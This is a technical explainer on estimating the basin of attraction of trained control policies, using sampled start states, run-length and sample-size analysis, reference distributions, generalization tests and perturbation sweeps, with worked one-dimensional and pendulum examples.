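# Measuring the basin of attraction of a trained control policy

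## What is the basin of attraction of a trained policy?

A control policy is a rule that maps the observed state of a system to an action. For a robot that balances a pole, the state is the pole's angle and speed, and the action is a motor torque. In a trained policy, the rule is usually a neural network whose weights were set by a learning algorithm. The policy runs in a loop with the system it controls, and it brings the system to the goal from some start states but not from others. For example, the robot may be able to right the pole from a slight tilt but not from a steep one. The policy's basin of attraction is the set of all start states from which it brings the system to the goal.

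Engineers measure basins to learn where they can trust a controller and to chain controllers together, so that one carries the system into the basin of the next. Basins are also of theoretical interest. Alex Flint (2020) argued in *The ground of optimization* that optimization is movement from a large basin to a small target, whether the system is a tree, a computer program or a robot. On that view, the size of a trained policy's basin might measure how strongly the policy and the system it controls optimize together, though judging whether it does requires exact definitions.

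### The closed loop and its basin

Write x(t) for the state at time step t and u(t) for the action. The physics of the system is a function f that gives the next state from the present state and action. A policy π fixes the action, u(t) = π(x(t)), and so the next state depends on the present state alone:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t)))

This combination of policy and controlled system is called the closed loop. Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause (2018), in *The Lyapunov Neural Network*, shorten the right-hand side to f_π(x). The shorthand fits because the closed loop is an ordinary dynamical system, with a state and a rule for the next state. The equation doesn't separate the part of the rule that came from physics from the part that came from training.

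A dynamical system may have attractors, which are sets of states it settles into. An attractor can be a single point, such as a pole upright and at rest, or a cycle, such as a steady walking gait. *MORALS* (Vieira, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues, 2023) defines attractors and their basins formally. A set A is an attractor if it has a neighbourhood N such that, when every state in N is run forward, the states that the trajectories still approach after an arbitrarily long time are exactly those in A. The basin of A is the largest set of states whose trajectories all converge to A.

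A closed loop can have several attractors, and training a policy towards one does not remove the others. One of the systems analyzed in *MORALS* is a simulated humanoid robot with a 67-dimensional state, controlled by a policy trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The analysis found two attractors, one desired and one undesired, each with its own basin. The method could not assign a band of states between the basins to either attractor.

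Convergence to an exact point is hard to check, both in simulation and in proofs. Some published proofs leave out a small disc around the goal state, and *Lyapunov Stability Learning with Nonlinear Control via Inductive Biases* (2025) points out that such a proof shows only that the controller brings the system to the disc. A more honest definition includes the disc as a target set, which is the set of states that count as success. The basin is then the set of start states from which the closed loop reaches the target set and stays there. The requirement to stay rules out a pole that swings through vertical at full speed, since it is within a degree of upright only for an instant. A sensible target set for a pole therefore bounds the speed as well as the angle.

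### Flint's optimizing systems

Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve towards a target set from any state in a larger basin, and continues to do so despite perturbations along the way. One of his examples is a short program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent, stepping repeatedly downhill on an error function. If someone pauses the program partway, replaces its current estimate with another number and resumes it, it will still arrive at the square root of two. A satellite in orbit is not an optimizing system, because after a nudge it follows a new orbit and never returns to the old one.

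The target set has to be smaller than the basin. Flint does not count a bottle cap as an optimizing system because it fails this condition. The cap keeps water molecules inside the bottle, which is a small set of places compared with everywhere they might go, but it cannot bring back a molecule that has got out, so its basin and its target set are the same.

He also declines to separate the thing that optimizes from the thing that it optimizes. The system is always the whole, engine and object together, and for a trained policy the whole is the closed loop. This is why the definition applies to a neural network without any inspection of the network. Whether a start state belongs to the basin depends on where the trajectory goes, and the trajectory depends on the network only through the actions it outputs. Two networks with quite different weights that return the same action in every state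 have the same basin. Vieira, Granados and colleagues (2022), in *Morse Graphs*, rely on exactly this when they treat robot controllers, learned ones included, as black boxes: their method needs only the ability to start the system in chosen states and run it forward for a short time. (The state x must contain everything that determines the next step. If the network has a memory of its own, the contents of that memory belong in x.)

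However, the basin does not show how the network computes its actions. Two networks that apply the same force in every state have the same basin, even if one plans how to reach the upright position and the other works like a lookup table.

Flint treats optimization as a matter of degree. A ball in a valley rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, so the ball and valley form an optimizing system, but a weak one, because a barrier across the slope is enough to stop the ball. If the system also includes a capable robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, the robot can lift the ball over the barrier. Flint describes "a continuous gradient of increasing robustness" between these two systems. He proposes measuring robustness by how many dimensions of the system can be disturbed without changing where it ends up, and by how large a disturbance it can withstand along each. The robot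 also adds new weaknesses, since a single flipped bit in its code may disable it or even reverse its goal.

In a review published beneath the essay, the reviewer objects that the clause about perturbations is redundant, because a state that has been pushed but remains inside the basin is just another start state from which the system reaches the target. The objection is correct for a single push to the state of a fixed closed loop. It does not cover continuing pushes, which can together drive the system out of the basin even if it would recover from each one alone, or changes to the loop itself, such as a heavier pole or a weaker motor. Flint would count many of these changes to the loop as changes of state too, since his states are configurations of the entire physical system, including the memory cells that hold the code. Control engineers usually include only a few variables in the state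 x and treat the weights and the motor as fixed, so under their convention a change of motor produces a different closed loop with a different basin.

### A basin that algebra can find

The simplest example with a basin worth measuring has one dimension. The controlled system, which engineers call the plant, obeys

dx/dt = x + u

where x is the distance from the goal at zero. With no control, x grows in proportion to itself, much as a small tilt of a pole does. The action u opposes the growth, but the motor is weak and u must stay between −1 and 1. The policy is u = −2x, clipped at the limit. Nobody needs to train a network to find this rule, but a network that had learned it would have precisely the basin that follows.

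While |x| is at most 0.5, the policy asks for no more than the motor can deliver. The closed loop is dx/dt = x − 2x = −x, and the state decays to zero. Beyond 0.5 the motor is at its limit, u = −1, and the closed loop becomes

dx/dt = x − 1

If x is between 0.5 and 1, the right-hand side is negative, so the state falls, slowly at first, until it enters the inner zone and decays to zero. At x = 1, the outward drift and the motor cancel, and the state stays where it is. Beyond 1, the right-hand side is positive and x grows without bound. The same holds for negative x with the signs reversed, so the basin is the open interval (−1, 1).

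If the motor's limit is halved to ±0.5 and the rule u = −2x stays the same, the motor reaches its limit at |x| = 0.25 and the outer zone obeys dx/dt = x − 0.5. The basin shrinks to (−0.5, 0.5), half its previous width. The basin is therefore a property of the whole closed loop, which includes the motor as well as the policy.

Aoustin and Formal'skii (2010), in *Ball on a Beam*, derive the general form. For a plant dy/dt = λy + du with λ positive and |u| at most u₀, a clipped linear policy that is strong enough to stabilize the origin has the basin |y| < |d|u₀/λ. With λ = d = 1, this gives the two intervals above. The policy's gain, the 2 in −2x, does not appear in the formula. A gain of 20 would return nearby states to the origin much faster but would not enlarge the basin. No other policy could enlarge it either, because outside the interval the drift exceeds the motor's full strength, so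 no admissible control can reach the origin.

Their own plant is a ball on a tilting beam. Its linear approximation has four dimensions but only one unstable direction, so the same inequality determines its basin. With a 19-volt limit on the motor and the beam starting level and at rest, the basin extends to a ball position 6.78 centimetres from the centre, where the ball's weight balances the largest torque the motor can hold. In simulations of the full nonlinear equations, the edge was in the same place. The authors believe that no other control could do better in the nonlinear system, but they say they have not proved it.

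All later calculations with the one-dimensional example use the target set |x| ≤ 0.05 and start states drawn from the region [−2, 2]. The basin (−1, 1) fills half of that region. Trajectories that enter the target set stay in it, because the state there only decays. From a start x₀ between 0.5 and 1, reaching the target set takes ln(5/(1 − x₀)) time units. This is 3.9 for a start at 0.9 and 6.2 for a start at 0.99, and it grows without bound as x₀ approaches 1. Flint allows for a version of his definition with a finite time horizon, and every simulation has one. With a horizon of 5 time units, only starts within about 0.966 of zero succeed, which is a slightly smaller set than the true basin.

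### The inverted pendulum, and estimates of its basin

Most published comparisons use a two-dimensional example, the inverted pendulum: a rod with a motor at its pivot, which the policy has to bring upright and hold there. Its state is the angle θ from upright and the angular velocity, and its equation of motion is

m l² θ'' = m g l sin θ − β θ' + u

with mass m, length l, gravity g, friction β and motor torque u. Near the top sin θ is close to θ, so gravity pushes the rod away from upright in proportion to its tilt, as in the one-dimensional plant. Further out the resemblance ends, because the pull of gravity is greatest when the rod is horizontal and then declines. How much the torque limit matters therefore depends on whether the motor can beat that maximum. In the version that Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control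 Lyapunov Functions*, use, the rod weighs 0.15 kilograms and is half a metre long, so gravity's torque never exceeds about 0.74 newton-metres, while the motor can supply 6. This motor can hold the rod at any angle. A motor with a limit of 0.5 could not, and a policy that simply pushed towards upright would lose many starts at rest that the stronger motor recovers.

Basin areas from different papers are hard to compare for this reason and because the papers measure angles differently. Ledesma Martin and Pauli train over angles up to 12 radians in either direction, nearly two full turns, so a rod that has made one full turn is in a new state. *Morse Graphs* wraps the angle, so a full turn brings the rod back to the same angle.

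Most published numbers are not basin sizes. The literature uses "region of attraction" both for the whole basin and for any subset of it that a method has identified. *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) uses the term for the full set of states that converge, and refers separately to an inner estimate. In *MORALS*, a region of attraction is a subset of the basin. This report uses "basin" for the whole set and "region of attraction estimate" for a set that a method claims lies inside it.

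An estimate of the basin can be much smaller than the basin itself. *MORALS* compares four methods on the same pendulum with the same fixed linear controller, so the true basin is identical in each case. The estimates cover 3%, 70%, 97% and 98% of it. Anyone who mistook the lowest estimate for the basin itself would judge the controller by a region less than a thirtieth of the true size.

Estimates from trained policies show the same thing. Ledesma Martin and Pauli certify their regions with a Lyapunov function, a function of the state whose steady fall along trajectories proves convergence. With their most successful type of network, the average certified area on the pendulum was 132. It rose to 821 when they extended the check outwards without retraining the policies. In *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026), training the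 controller and its certificate together produced a certified region 78.1 times the size of a baseline. Training the certificate alone, with the controller fixed, came within a factor of 1.16 of that result, so nearly all of the gain came from the certificate.

An estimate of this kind tends to understate the basin. This is acceptable to Richards and colleagues, whose method must never label an unsafe state as safe, but it makes policies harder to compare because the method may have understated one basin far more than another. Simulation from many start states avoids that bias but proves nothing about the states in between. *Region of Attraction Estimation for Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2026), a study of a two-wheeled balancing robot, combines the two approaches by certifying a core region and sampling the region around it.

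A practical question is how to measure the basin of a closed loop that nobody has a formula for, and how far to trust the result. The basin's size is also hard to interpret, because a policy whose basin is twice as wide as another's may be the stronger optimizer or may just have the better motor.

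## How is basin size estimated by sampling start states?

An engineer who has no formula for a basin can still estimate its size by starting the closed loop from many randomly chosen states and counting the runs that succeed. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a probability distribution over start states (the reference distribution).
2. Draw N start states from it, independently of one another.
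3. Run the closed loop from each.
4. Label each run a success if it reaches the target set and stays there.
5. Report M/N, where M is the number of successes.

The fraction M/N estimates the basin share, the probability that a start drawn from the reference distribution lies in the basin. In the one-dimensional example, the basin (−1, 1) fills half of the region [−2, 2], so about 500 of 1,000 starts drawn uniformly from that region would succeed.

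Physicists call the basin share "basin stability". Menck, Heitzig and colleagues introduced the name and the method in *How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm* (2013), while studying systems that can settle into more than one stable state, such as power grids and the Amazon rainforest. They objected that the usual test of stability, which measures how fast a system recovers from a very small disturbance, describes only the immediate surroundings of the stable state. In their simple model of the Amazon, forest cover recovers if it is above a threshold and dies back to savanna if it is below. A drier climate raises the threshold, so the forest's basin shrinks and less deforestation is enough to destroy it. Yet the speed of recovery from a small loss stays the same until the forest state disappears. Similarly, a higher gain in the one-dimensional plant speeds up recovery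 without enlarging the basin.

Menck and colleagues sampled start states because they could not compute the basin's volume directly. Their networks had at least 100 oscillators with three variables each, so at least 300 dimensions. Even for convex sets (sets with no dents or holes), the best volume algorithms need a number of steps that grows as the fourth power of the dimension, and these basins were not convex. They therefore estimated the fraction of a chosen region that the basin fills, instead of its absolute volume.

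### Deciding whether a run succeeded

Every simulation has to stop, so the experimenter must decide from a finite record whether the run converged. This is easy when the target set is a trapping region, meaning that trajectories that enter it never leave. Schultz, Menck and colleagues (2016), in *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation*, define the basin for practical purposes as all the states that enter and stay in such a region. The target set |x| ≤ 0.05 in the one-dimensional example is a trapping region, so a run can stop once it gets there. A band of angles around upright is not a trapping region for a pendulum, because the pendulum can swing straight through it. If no trapping region is known, the usual substitute is to require the state to remain in the target set for some minimum time. This is weaker evidence, because a policy might hold the pole up for ten seconds and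 then drop it.

Walking robots never come to rest, so their target is a cycle of states. Two robots walking with the same gait half a stride apart have both succeeded, so the label should depend on the distance from the whole cycle or on the pattern of movement late in the run. Brzeski, Lazarek and colleagues (2016), in *Basin stability approach for quantifying responses of multistable systems with parameters mismatch*, labelled runs by pattern in a study of vibrating machinery. One of their systems was a shaken mass with a pendulum attached to absorb the vibration. The pendulum can hang still, swing in one kind of resonance with the shaking, or rotate in another, and they counted how often each motion occurred. The distinction matters because only one of the possible motions damps the vibration well, and some of the others can make it worse.

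Failed runs are worth labelling too, because a bare count of failures does not distinguish a robot that fell over from one that settled into a stable but useless posture. A policy may have unintended attractors, like the second attractor of the simulated humanoid in *MORALS*. Rare attractors are easy to miss. In *Basin stability and limit cycles in a conceptual model*, Wunderling, Gelbrecht and colleagues (2020) ran more than 3.5 billion simulations of five interacting parts of the climate system, each of which can tip from one state to another. In 0.6% of the simulations, the system entered a repeating cycle instead of settling, usually between the Greenland ice sheet and the Atlantic overturning circulation. A random sample of 100 of those simulations would contain no cycles about 55% of the time. A labelling rule that requires the state to stop moving would also fail on the cycles, and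 Wunderling and colleagues used a separate algorithm to detect them.

Many trained policies choose their actions partly at random. Two runs from the same start can then end differently, so each start has a probability of success instead of being simply inside or outside the basin. Users often switch off the randomness after training and apply the average action, which produces a different closed loop. *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control* (Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues, 2017) reports that a linear policy for a simulated two-legged walker earned 4,881 points with random actions and 5,234 with average ones. A basin measurement should therefore use whichever version will be deployed.

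Lindner and Hellmann (2018), in *Stochastic basins of attraction and generalized committor functions*, extend the sampling method to systems with randomness. They draw a start state, run the system for a random time and check whether it ends in the target set. The fraction of runs that do is their generalized basin stability. The method needs only one run per start state and has the same sampling error as in the deterministic case. The run time can be drawn from a uniform distribution between zero and some limit, or from an exponential distribution, which is equivalent to a fixed chance of stopping at every step. If the system is deterministic and well behaved, both versions approach ordinary basin membership as the typical run time grows.

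The method also gives sensible answers for policies that hold the target for a long time and then lose it. Suppose that a policy starts in the target set, has a probability p of leaving it at each step, and never returns. If the chance of stopping at each step is ε, so that the typical run lasts about 1/ε steps, Lindner and Hellmann's formula for the success probability is

ε / (1 − (1 − ε)(1 − p))

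With p = 0.001, this comes to 91% when runs last about 100 steps and 9% when they last about 10,000. Strictly speaking, this policy's target set has no basin, because every run eventually leaves the set. An estimate of basin size is therefore meaningful only if the time scale is reported with it.

A policy with memory also needs a starting memory, and the simplest choice is to clear it before every run. This measures only the part of the basin where the policy has no earlier observations. A robot tripped in mid-stride still has observations from before the trip in its memory, and it may recover better or worse than the same robot switched on in the same position. To measure that case, the evaluator can run the policy normally for a while, record the memory, position and speed, and then change only the position and speed.

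### How long each run should last

In the one-dimensional example, setting the arrival time ln(5/(1 − x₀)) equal to the run length T gives the furthest start that succeeds in time:

x₀ = 1 − 5e^(−T)

With T = 3, the measured basin is |x| < 0.75, and with T = 5 it is |x| < 0.97. In both cases, runs that started between the measured boundary and |x| = 1 were still moving toward the target when the simulation stopped.

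The labelling rule determines whether this error raises or lowers the estimate. Some tests count a run as a success if it has not failed by the end, for example if the pole has not yet fallen. Suppose a run in the one-dimensional example fails when it leaves [−2, 2]. A run that starts at x₀, slightly above 1, drifts away slowly at first and takes ln(1/(x₀ − 1)) time units to reach 2. Runs that start between 1 and 1 + e^(−T) are therefore still in the region when they stop at time T, and this rule counts them as successes. The table shows the share of [−2, 2] that each rule would count as successes with unlimited samples, when the true share is 0.5.

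| Run length T | Share that has reached the target | Share that has not left the region |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.376 | 0.525 |
| 5 | 0.483 | 0.503 |
| 8 | 0.499 | 0.500 |

The true value lies between the two columns. An evaluator can get both columns from the same runs by adding a third label, "undecided", for runs that have neither reached the target nor failed. At T = 3, 15% of the runs are undecided. Rerunning only those for longer takes less computation than lengthening every run. More samples do not help, because a million runs of length 3 would still give 0.376, only more precisely. Brzeski and colleagues offer no general rule for the run length and recommend setting it separately for each system.

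A time limit can also be a legitimate part of the definition, since a robot that needs an hour to get up has failed for most purposes. *Constrained basin stability for studying transient phenomena in dynamical systems* generalizes basin stability to depend on what happens during the return as well as on where the system ends up. In one application, a model of the Earth's carbon cycle, the stability measure depends on the return time. The uniform version of Lindner and Hellmann's method has a similar effect. If the run time is drawn uniformly between 0 and 5, a start at 0.9 in the one-dimensional example counts as a success only 22% of the time, because it takes 3.9 time units to arrive.

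### How many runs are enough

Each run is like a toss of a biased coin that comes up heads with probability p, where p is the basin share. The standard error of the estimate is therefore

√(p(1 − p)/N)

For p = 0.5 and N = 1,000, the sampling error is 1.6 percentage points. Menck and colleagues gave the example of 500 runs, which keeps the error below 2.3 points for any p. Halving the error takes four times as many runs. In the one-dimensional example with N = 1,000, the run length T should be more than 5, because at T = 5 the bias of the "has reached the target" rule is as large as the sampling error.

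Smaller basins need more runs to reach the same relative error. If a basin fills a small fraction p of the region, the relative error after N runs is about 1/√(Np). An estimate to within 10% therefore takes about 100/p runs, or about 100,000 for a basin that fills a thousandth of the region.

The formula breaks down when every run succeeds, because it gives an error of zero even though 50 successes in 50 runs don't rule out failure. Instead, an evaluator can find the highest failure rate q that would still leave a reasonable chance of N successes in a row. That chance is (1 − q)^N, which is about e^(−qN) for small q. It falls to 5% when qN = ln 20, or about 3, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after N runs without a failure is about 3/N. Showing that a policy fails from fewer than 1 in 10,000 starts therefore takes about 30,000 runs if none fail, or about 47,000 if one does.

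Brzeski and colleagues recommend at least 100 runs in most cases. That is enough to find the main attractors, but 100 runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above 3%. For their pendulum, they ran 1,000 simulations in each of several narrow bands of shaking frequency. In one band, every run ended in the resonance they were looking for, and they concluded that they could be "nearly sure" of that outcome. By the 3/N rule, the chance of a different outcome could still be as high as 0.3%. In the neighbouring band, the estimated probability of reaching the resonance was 0.992, so about 8 runs in 1,000 ended in a different outcome.

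These bounds assume independent draws and hold only for starts from the same reference distribution. They also describe how many runs are needed when every start is drawn without using earlier results. An evaluator who uses earlier results to choose later starts can often learn more from fewer runs.

### Rough edges and rounding errors

A tiny error in the simulation can push a trajectory near the edge of a basin to the wrong side. If the edge is smooth, this affects very few starts. Some systems have fractal edges, which look just as intricate under any magnification, and then a considerable part of the region can be close to an edge. If the simulation represents each start only to within an error ε, the fraction of starts with an uncertain outcome shrinks in proportion to ε for a smooth edge, and in proportion to ε^α, with α below 1, for a fractal one. With α = 0.1, halving that fraction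 would take a thousandfold improvement in accuracy.

Schultz and colleagues tested how much numerical precision affects the estimated share. They simulated a periodically driven pendulum, which has four main attractors with fractal boundaries between their basins, and varied the number of significant digits the computer kept, up to 16. In a fixed set of 50 starts, some ended at different attractors depending on the number of digits, but the basin shares hardly changed. With 1,000 starts, most of the lower-precision estimates were within one standard error of the highest-precision estimate, and the deviations showed no trend. This is probably because rounding errors move about as many trajectories into a basin as out of it.

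The method failed on Schultz and colleagues' other test case, a simple mathematical map with three attractors whose basins are intermingled. These basins are riddled, meaning that every point in one has pieces of another attractor's basin arbitrarily close to it, so the basins have no interior. The estimated shares varied by up to 50% with the numerical precision, again with no trend. In a small area that contained no attractor, they varied by up to about 20%. Close to one of the attractors, where its own basin fills almost all of the space, the variation mostly stayed within one standard error.

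Training a neural network does not guarantee that the basin will have a smooth edge, and many networks run in single precision, which keeps about seven significant digits. Schultz and colleagues suggest a check that takes little computation, which is to estimate the share at high precision and again at lower precision, for example double and single. If the difference is smaller than the standard error, rounding is not a problem for that estimate. Both sets of runs need the same start states, because otherwise the difference would also include sampling error.

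### The choice of reference distribution

A basin share is nearly meaningless without the distribution the start states were drawn from. In the one-dimensional example, the basin is always (−1, 1), but it contains 50% of starts drawn uniformly from [−2, 2] and 83% of starts drawn uniformly from [−1.2, 1.2]. If the starts follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the share is 95% with a standard deviation of 0.5 and 38% with a standard deviation of 2.

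The choice of sampling range can also change how policies rank. Suppose a second motor can push with a force of 1.6 to the left but only 0.8 to the right. With the same clipped policy, its basin is (−0.8, 1.6). This lopsided motor scores higher than the symmetric one on [−2, 2], with a share of 0.6 against 0.5, but lower on [−1, 1], with 0.9 against 1. Both comparisons are correct, because the lopsided motor recovers from a wider range of states in total but fails on some moderate deviations that the symmetric motor handles.

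Schultz and colleagues use the distribution of start states to represent what is known about which disturbances are likely. This is the natural choice for a robot with a known job. Brzeski and colleagues likewise limit their starts to states the machine can get into, although they note that a wider set gives a better overview of what the system might do. Both the restricted and the wider set are reasonable, but they give different estimates of basin size for the same machine.

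Menck and colleagues recommend sampling from a region in which the share typically exceeds one sixth, because 500 runs then keep the relative error below 10%. This is efficient, but the region is chosen partly to suit the basin, so the resulting share has little meaning as an absolute number. They wanted to know whether the share falls as networks become more random, and they repeated the analysis with a different region to check that the answer did not change. When comparing two policies, the equivalent precaution is to fix the distribution of start states before measuring either policy, then repeat the comparison with a second distribution.

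The estimate can depend on which variable the evaluator samples uniformly. A pendulum's state consists of an angle and a speed, and an evaluator could draw either the speed or the kinetic energy uniformly. Drawing the energy uniformly produces more fast starts, because energy grows with the square of speed. A policy that copes badly with high speeds would then have a lower share of successful starts than if the speed were drawn uniformly.

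### Volume in many dimensions

The standard error does not depend on the number of dimensions. Each run gives one success or one failure whether the start state has one dimension or 67, so 1,000 runs determine the share equally well in both cases. Schultz and colleagues point out that only the time needed to see where each run settles may grow with the number of dimensions. This is the main advantage of sampling over a grid, which would need 2^67 points to cover just two values of each of 67 variables.

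In a high-dimensional state space, a small change in a basin's width in every direction causes a large change in its volume. If a basin shrinks by 10% in every direction, its volume is multiplied by 0.9 once for each dimension. That leaves 90% of the volume in one dimension, but only 0.9^67, or 0.09%, in the 67 dimensions of the *MORALS* humanoid. Even a 1% shrinkage in every direction would remove about half of the humanoid basin's volume. Two humanoid policies whose basins differ in volume by a factor of a thousand may therefore differ by only 11% in how far they can recover in each direction. If the two basins have the same shape, the 67th root of the ratio of their volumes gives the ratio of their widths.

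If start states are drawn uniformly from a 67-dimensional box, 99.9% of them have at least one variable in the outermost tenth of its range. Almost every test of the humanoid would begin with some joint near its limit or moving at nearly its top speed, so the result would mostly describe how the policy behaves from extreme states.

The shape of the basin can matter even more than its width. If the basin is a ball that just touches every side of the box, the policy recovers from any deviation in a single variable, up to the limit of its range. This ball fills 79% of the box in two dimensions, where it is a circle in a square, but less than one part in 10^41 in 67 dimensions. No feasible number of runs would then find a success, so an evaluator would report a share of zero even though most engineers would call the policy robust.

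A reference distribution concentrated around the system's normal motion avoids this problem. One way to build it is to draw a random direction away from the target and then a distance along it, so that small and moderate deviations get as much weight as large ones. For the ball-shaped basin, with distances up to the ball's radius, the share would be 1. However, the share no longer measures volume in the ordinary sense.

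### Starting trained policies outside their training states

The most convenient reference distribution for a trained policy is the one its training start states were drawn from. It also gives the most favorable estimate, because training adjusts the policy to do well from those starts. Several experiments have tested trained policies from other starts, but most measured rewards or distances. Their results show that performance drops outside the training states, but they do not give the share of starts that lie in the basin.

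Rajeswaran and colleagues trained policies on standard simulated robots, including a walker, a one-legged hopper and a swimmer. The policies were simple functions with far fewer parameters than a typical neural network, but their scores were competitive. For the walker, their better type of policy scored 5,867 with average actions, compared with 5,594 for a published neural network. These benchmarks start the robot in a very narrow range of states. The trained walker walked well if it started upright and close to its usual gait, but it fell after a small disturbance and could not get up. The swimmer could not turn when its heading changed. The benchmark score did not reflect these failures because it was measured from the same narrow range of starts.

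They then trained policies from more varied starts. The walker sometimes started lying on the ground, and the swimmer started with a random heading. To compare the policies, they turned the swimmer by up to 90 degrees or pushed the walker and the hopper for half a second, and measured how far the robots travelled. None of the policies had been trained with such disturbances. The policies trained from varied starts did best. The new tasks also had different rewards and physical parameters, but one comparison was between policies trained from narrow and from varied starts, both without early termination, so the starts are the most likely cause.

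Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, trained neural network policies to control a simulated arm throwing a ball at a goal. They trained each policy on between 1 and 100 random seeds, each of which fixes a start state and a goal position, and tested it on 100 new seeds. They then moved the starts outwards by multiplying the test start states by a factor of up to 100. The table gives the average total reward, for which values closer to zero are better.

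| Training seeds | Starts unchanged | Starts × 20 | Starts × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −101.09 | −101.13 | −110.31 |
| 10 | −53.67 | −56.69 | −70.66 |
| 100 | −49.68 | −50.32 | −58.85 |

Multiplying the starts by 20 made little difference, and multiplying them by 100 lowered the score by between 9 and 17 points. Going from one training seed to ten raised it by far more than that. These numbers cannot be converted into basin shares, because an average loss of 9 points might mean that every throw was slightly worse, or that a few throws failed completely and most were as good as before.

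In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) distinguished familiar from unfamiliar starts more precisely. They divided a system's states into those the policy itself visits, those some other policy could reach from the same starting point, and those no policy could reach. They tested a neural network that played Amidar, an Atari game in which the player earns points by travelling along the line segments of a grid while avoiding five enemies. They rebuilt the game so that they could edit its state before play began.

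They produced states that another policy could reach by letting the network play for a while and then taking 10 or 20 random actions, or by handing it a game that a person or a different network had begun. They produced unreachable states by making small changes to the board, such as removing some enemies, moving one enemy along its path, adding a line segment, marking up to four segments as already travelled or placing the player somewhere new. None of these changes was designed to fool the network. In one example, marking a single segment as travelled cut the network's reward by a factor of ten, even though it left the level closer to completion. The network did worst with marked segments and new player positions. In those games, the player often stood still until an enemy caught it, sometimes before completing a single segment.

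A failure from a new start may mean that the policy is poor or that no policy could succeed from there. In the one-dimensional example, no policy can recover from a start at 1.5. To distinguish the two cases, Witty and colleagues trained a separate network on each kind of changed board. The network trained with marked segments earned 77% of the original network's normal reward, and the one trained with new player positions earned 90%. Those boards were clearly playable, so the original network's failures on them were due to its policy. The comparison was less informative for boards with enemies removed, where even the network trained on them reached only 14%.

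Their results also show that an evaluator can't determine the basin without running the network, by using the network's own estimates of the future reward from each state. Those estimates were about right on average for familiar states but too high for all the unfamiliar ones, and the overestimate was largest where the network played worst.

More varied experience in training helped here as well. When each training game began with 50 random actions, the network earned almost twice as much from the human starts and on all the changed boards. *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) later reported the same pattern in a navigation task. Agents trained on 40 start states and were then tested on 40 new reachable starts and 40 unreachable ones, which kept the agent and the goal in the same places but used a layout that had not occurred in training. Agents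 that learned from a more diverse store of past experience did better on both sets, although their training performance was almost the same.

*Explore-Go* (2024) offers an explanation for the improvement on states that exploration could not have reached. In a small set of training states, an irrelevant feature such as the background colour may coincide with the correct action, and the policy may learn to rely on it. Training on more states breaks the coincidence, so the policy is more likely to ignore the colour, even one that did not appear in training. The argument is based on a constructed example, but it fits the results from both Amidar and the navigation task.

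The extra exploration from random actions in training takes the policy to many states that it would not visit on its own, so a start state that looks new to an evaluator may have appeared in training. Witty and colleagues note that outside evaluators often have no record of the training runs. Unreachable states avoid this problem because they cannot have occurred in training, but producing them requires a simulator whose state can be edited directly.

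## What do perturbation sweeps show that start states do not?

A test from a chosen start state disturbs the system only once, before the run begins. In use, a robot may have to lean into a steady wind, act on a faulty sensor or carry a load heavier than any it trained with. A perturbation sweep applies disturbances like these at increasing strength and records how often the policy still succeeds. Two policies with the same basin can perform very differently in a sweep if the disturbance changes the equations of motion while it lasts. A sweep that only moves the state adds no information beyond tests from start states.

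### Kinds of perturbation

Perturbations differ in which part of the closed loop they change:

- A jump changes the state in an instant, as when a blow gives a robot an extra metre per second of speed.
- A held force adds a term to the equations of motion for a certain time.
- Noise adds a term that varies at random and never stops.
- Altered sensing or actuation changes what the policy receives or what happens to its output. Examples are a biased sensor, a delay and a weakened motor.
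- Altered physical parameters change the controlled system itself, for example through extra mass or a slippery floor.

A jump in the state is equivalent to a new start state, because the next state of a closed loop depends only on the current one. If the policy has memory, the start state must include the memory as it was before the jump. All other perturbations change the closed loop while they last, so the original basin doesn't apply until they end. When a held force stops, the original equations apply again, and the policy recovers if the state is still inside the original basin.

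### Two policies with the same basin

The one-dimensional example shows how much the basin can leave out. With an external push w, the plant obeys

dx/dt = x + u + w

and the policy is u = −kx, clipped at ±1. With no push, the basin is (−1, 1) for a gain of k = 2 and also for k = 10.

Suppose that a constant push w begins while the state is at zero. Near zero the motor is within its limit, so dx/dt = (1 − k)x + w, and the state drifts towards the point x = w/(k − 1), where the motor balances the push. It can settle there only if the motor has not yet reached its limit, which requires x to be at most 1/k. Combining the two conditions gives

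w ≤ (k − 1)/k

The largest push that the policy can withstand indefinitely is 0.5 for k = 2 and 0.9 for k = 10. The low-gain policy fails under a smaller push because it responds too weakly at first. Under a push of 0.5, its motor reaches full force only at x = 0.5, where the plant's drift and the push together equal that force.

For a push that lasts only a time τ, the policy recovers if x is still below 1 when the push stops. Solving the equations for a push that starts at x = 0 gives the size that just defeats the policy:

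w = c/(1 − e^(−cτ)), where c = (k − 1)/k

| Duration of push | Defeating push, k = 2 | Defeating push, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.25 | 10.46 |
| 1 | 1.27 | 1.52 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

A very short push of strength w and duration τ shifts the state almost instantly by wτ. Both policies fail when that shift reaches about 1, the edge of the basin, and their limits differ by only 2%. When the push lasts 10 time units, the high-gain policy can withstand a push 1.8 times as strong as the other policy can.

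*Resilience of dynamical systems* (2021), a review, calls the general form of this limit the intensity of attraction. Suppose a push can vary over time but never exceed some maximum strength. The intensity is the smallest maximum at which some push can drive the system away from its attractor for good. In the one-dimensional example the worst push is a steady one, so the intensity is (k − 1)/k. In a system that swings, a push that alternates in time with the swing may drive the system away when a steady push of the same strength would not, so a sweep that uses only steady forces can overestimate the intensity. The review also cites a proof that if the system's equations are changed by less than the intensity, some trapping region still contains the attractors of both the original and the altered system.

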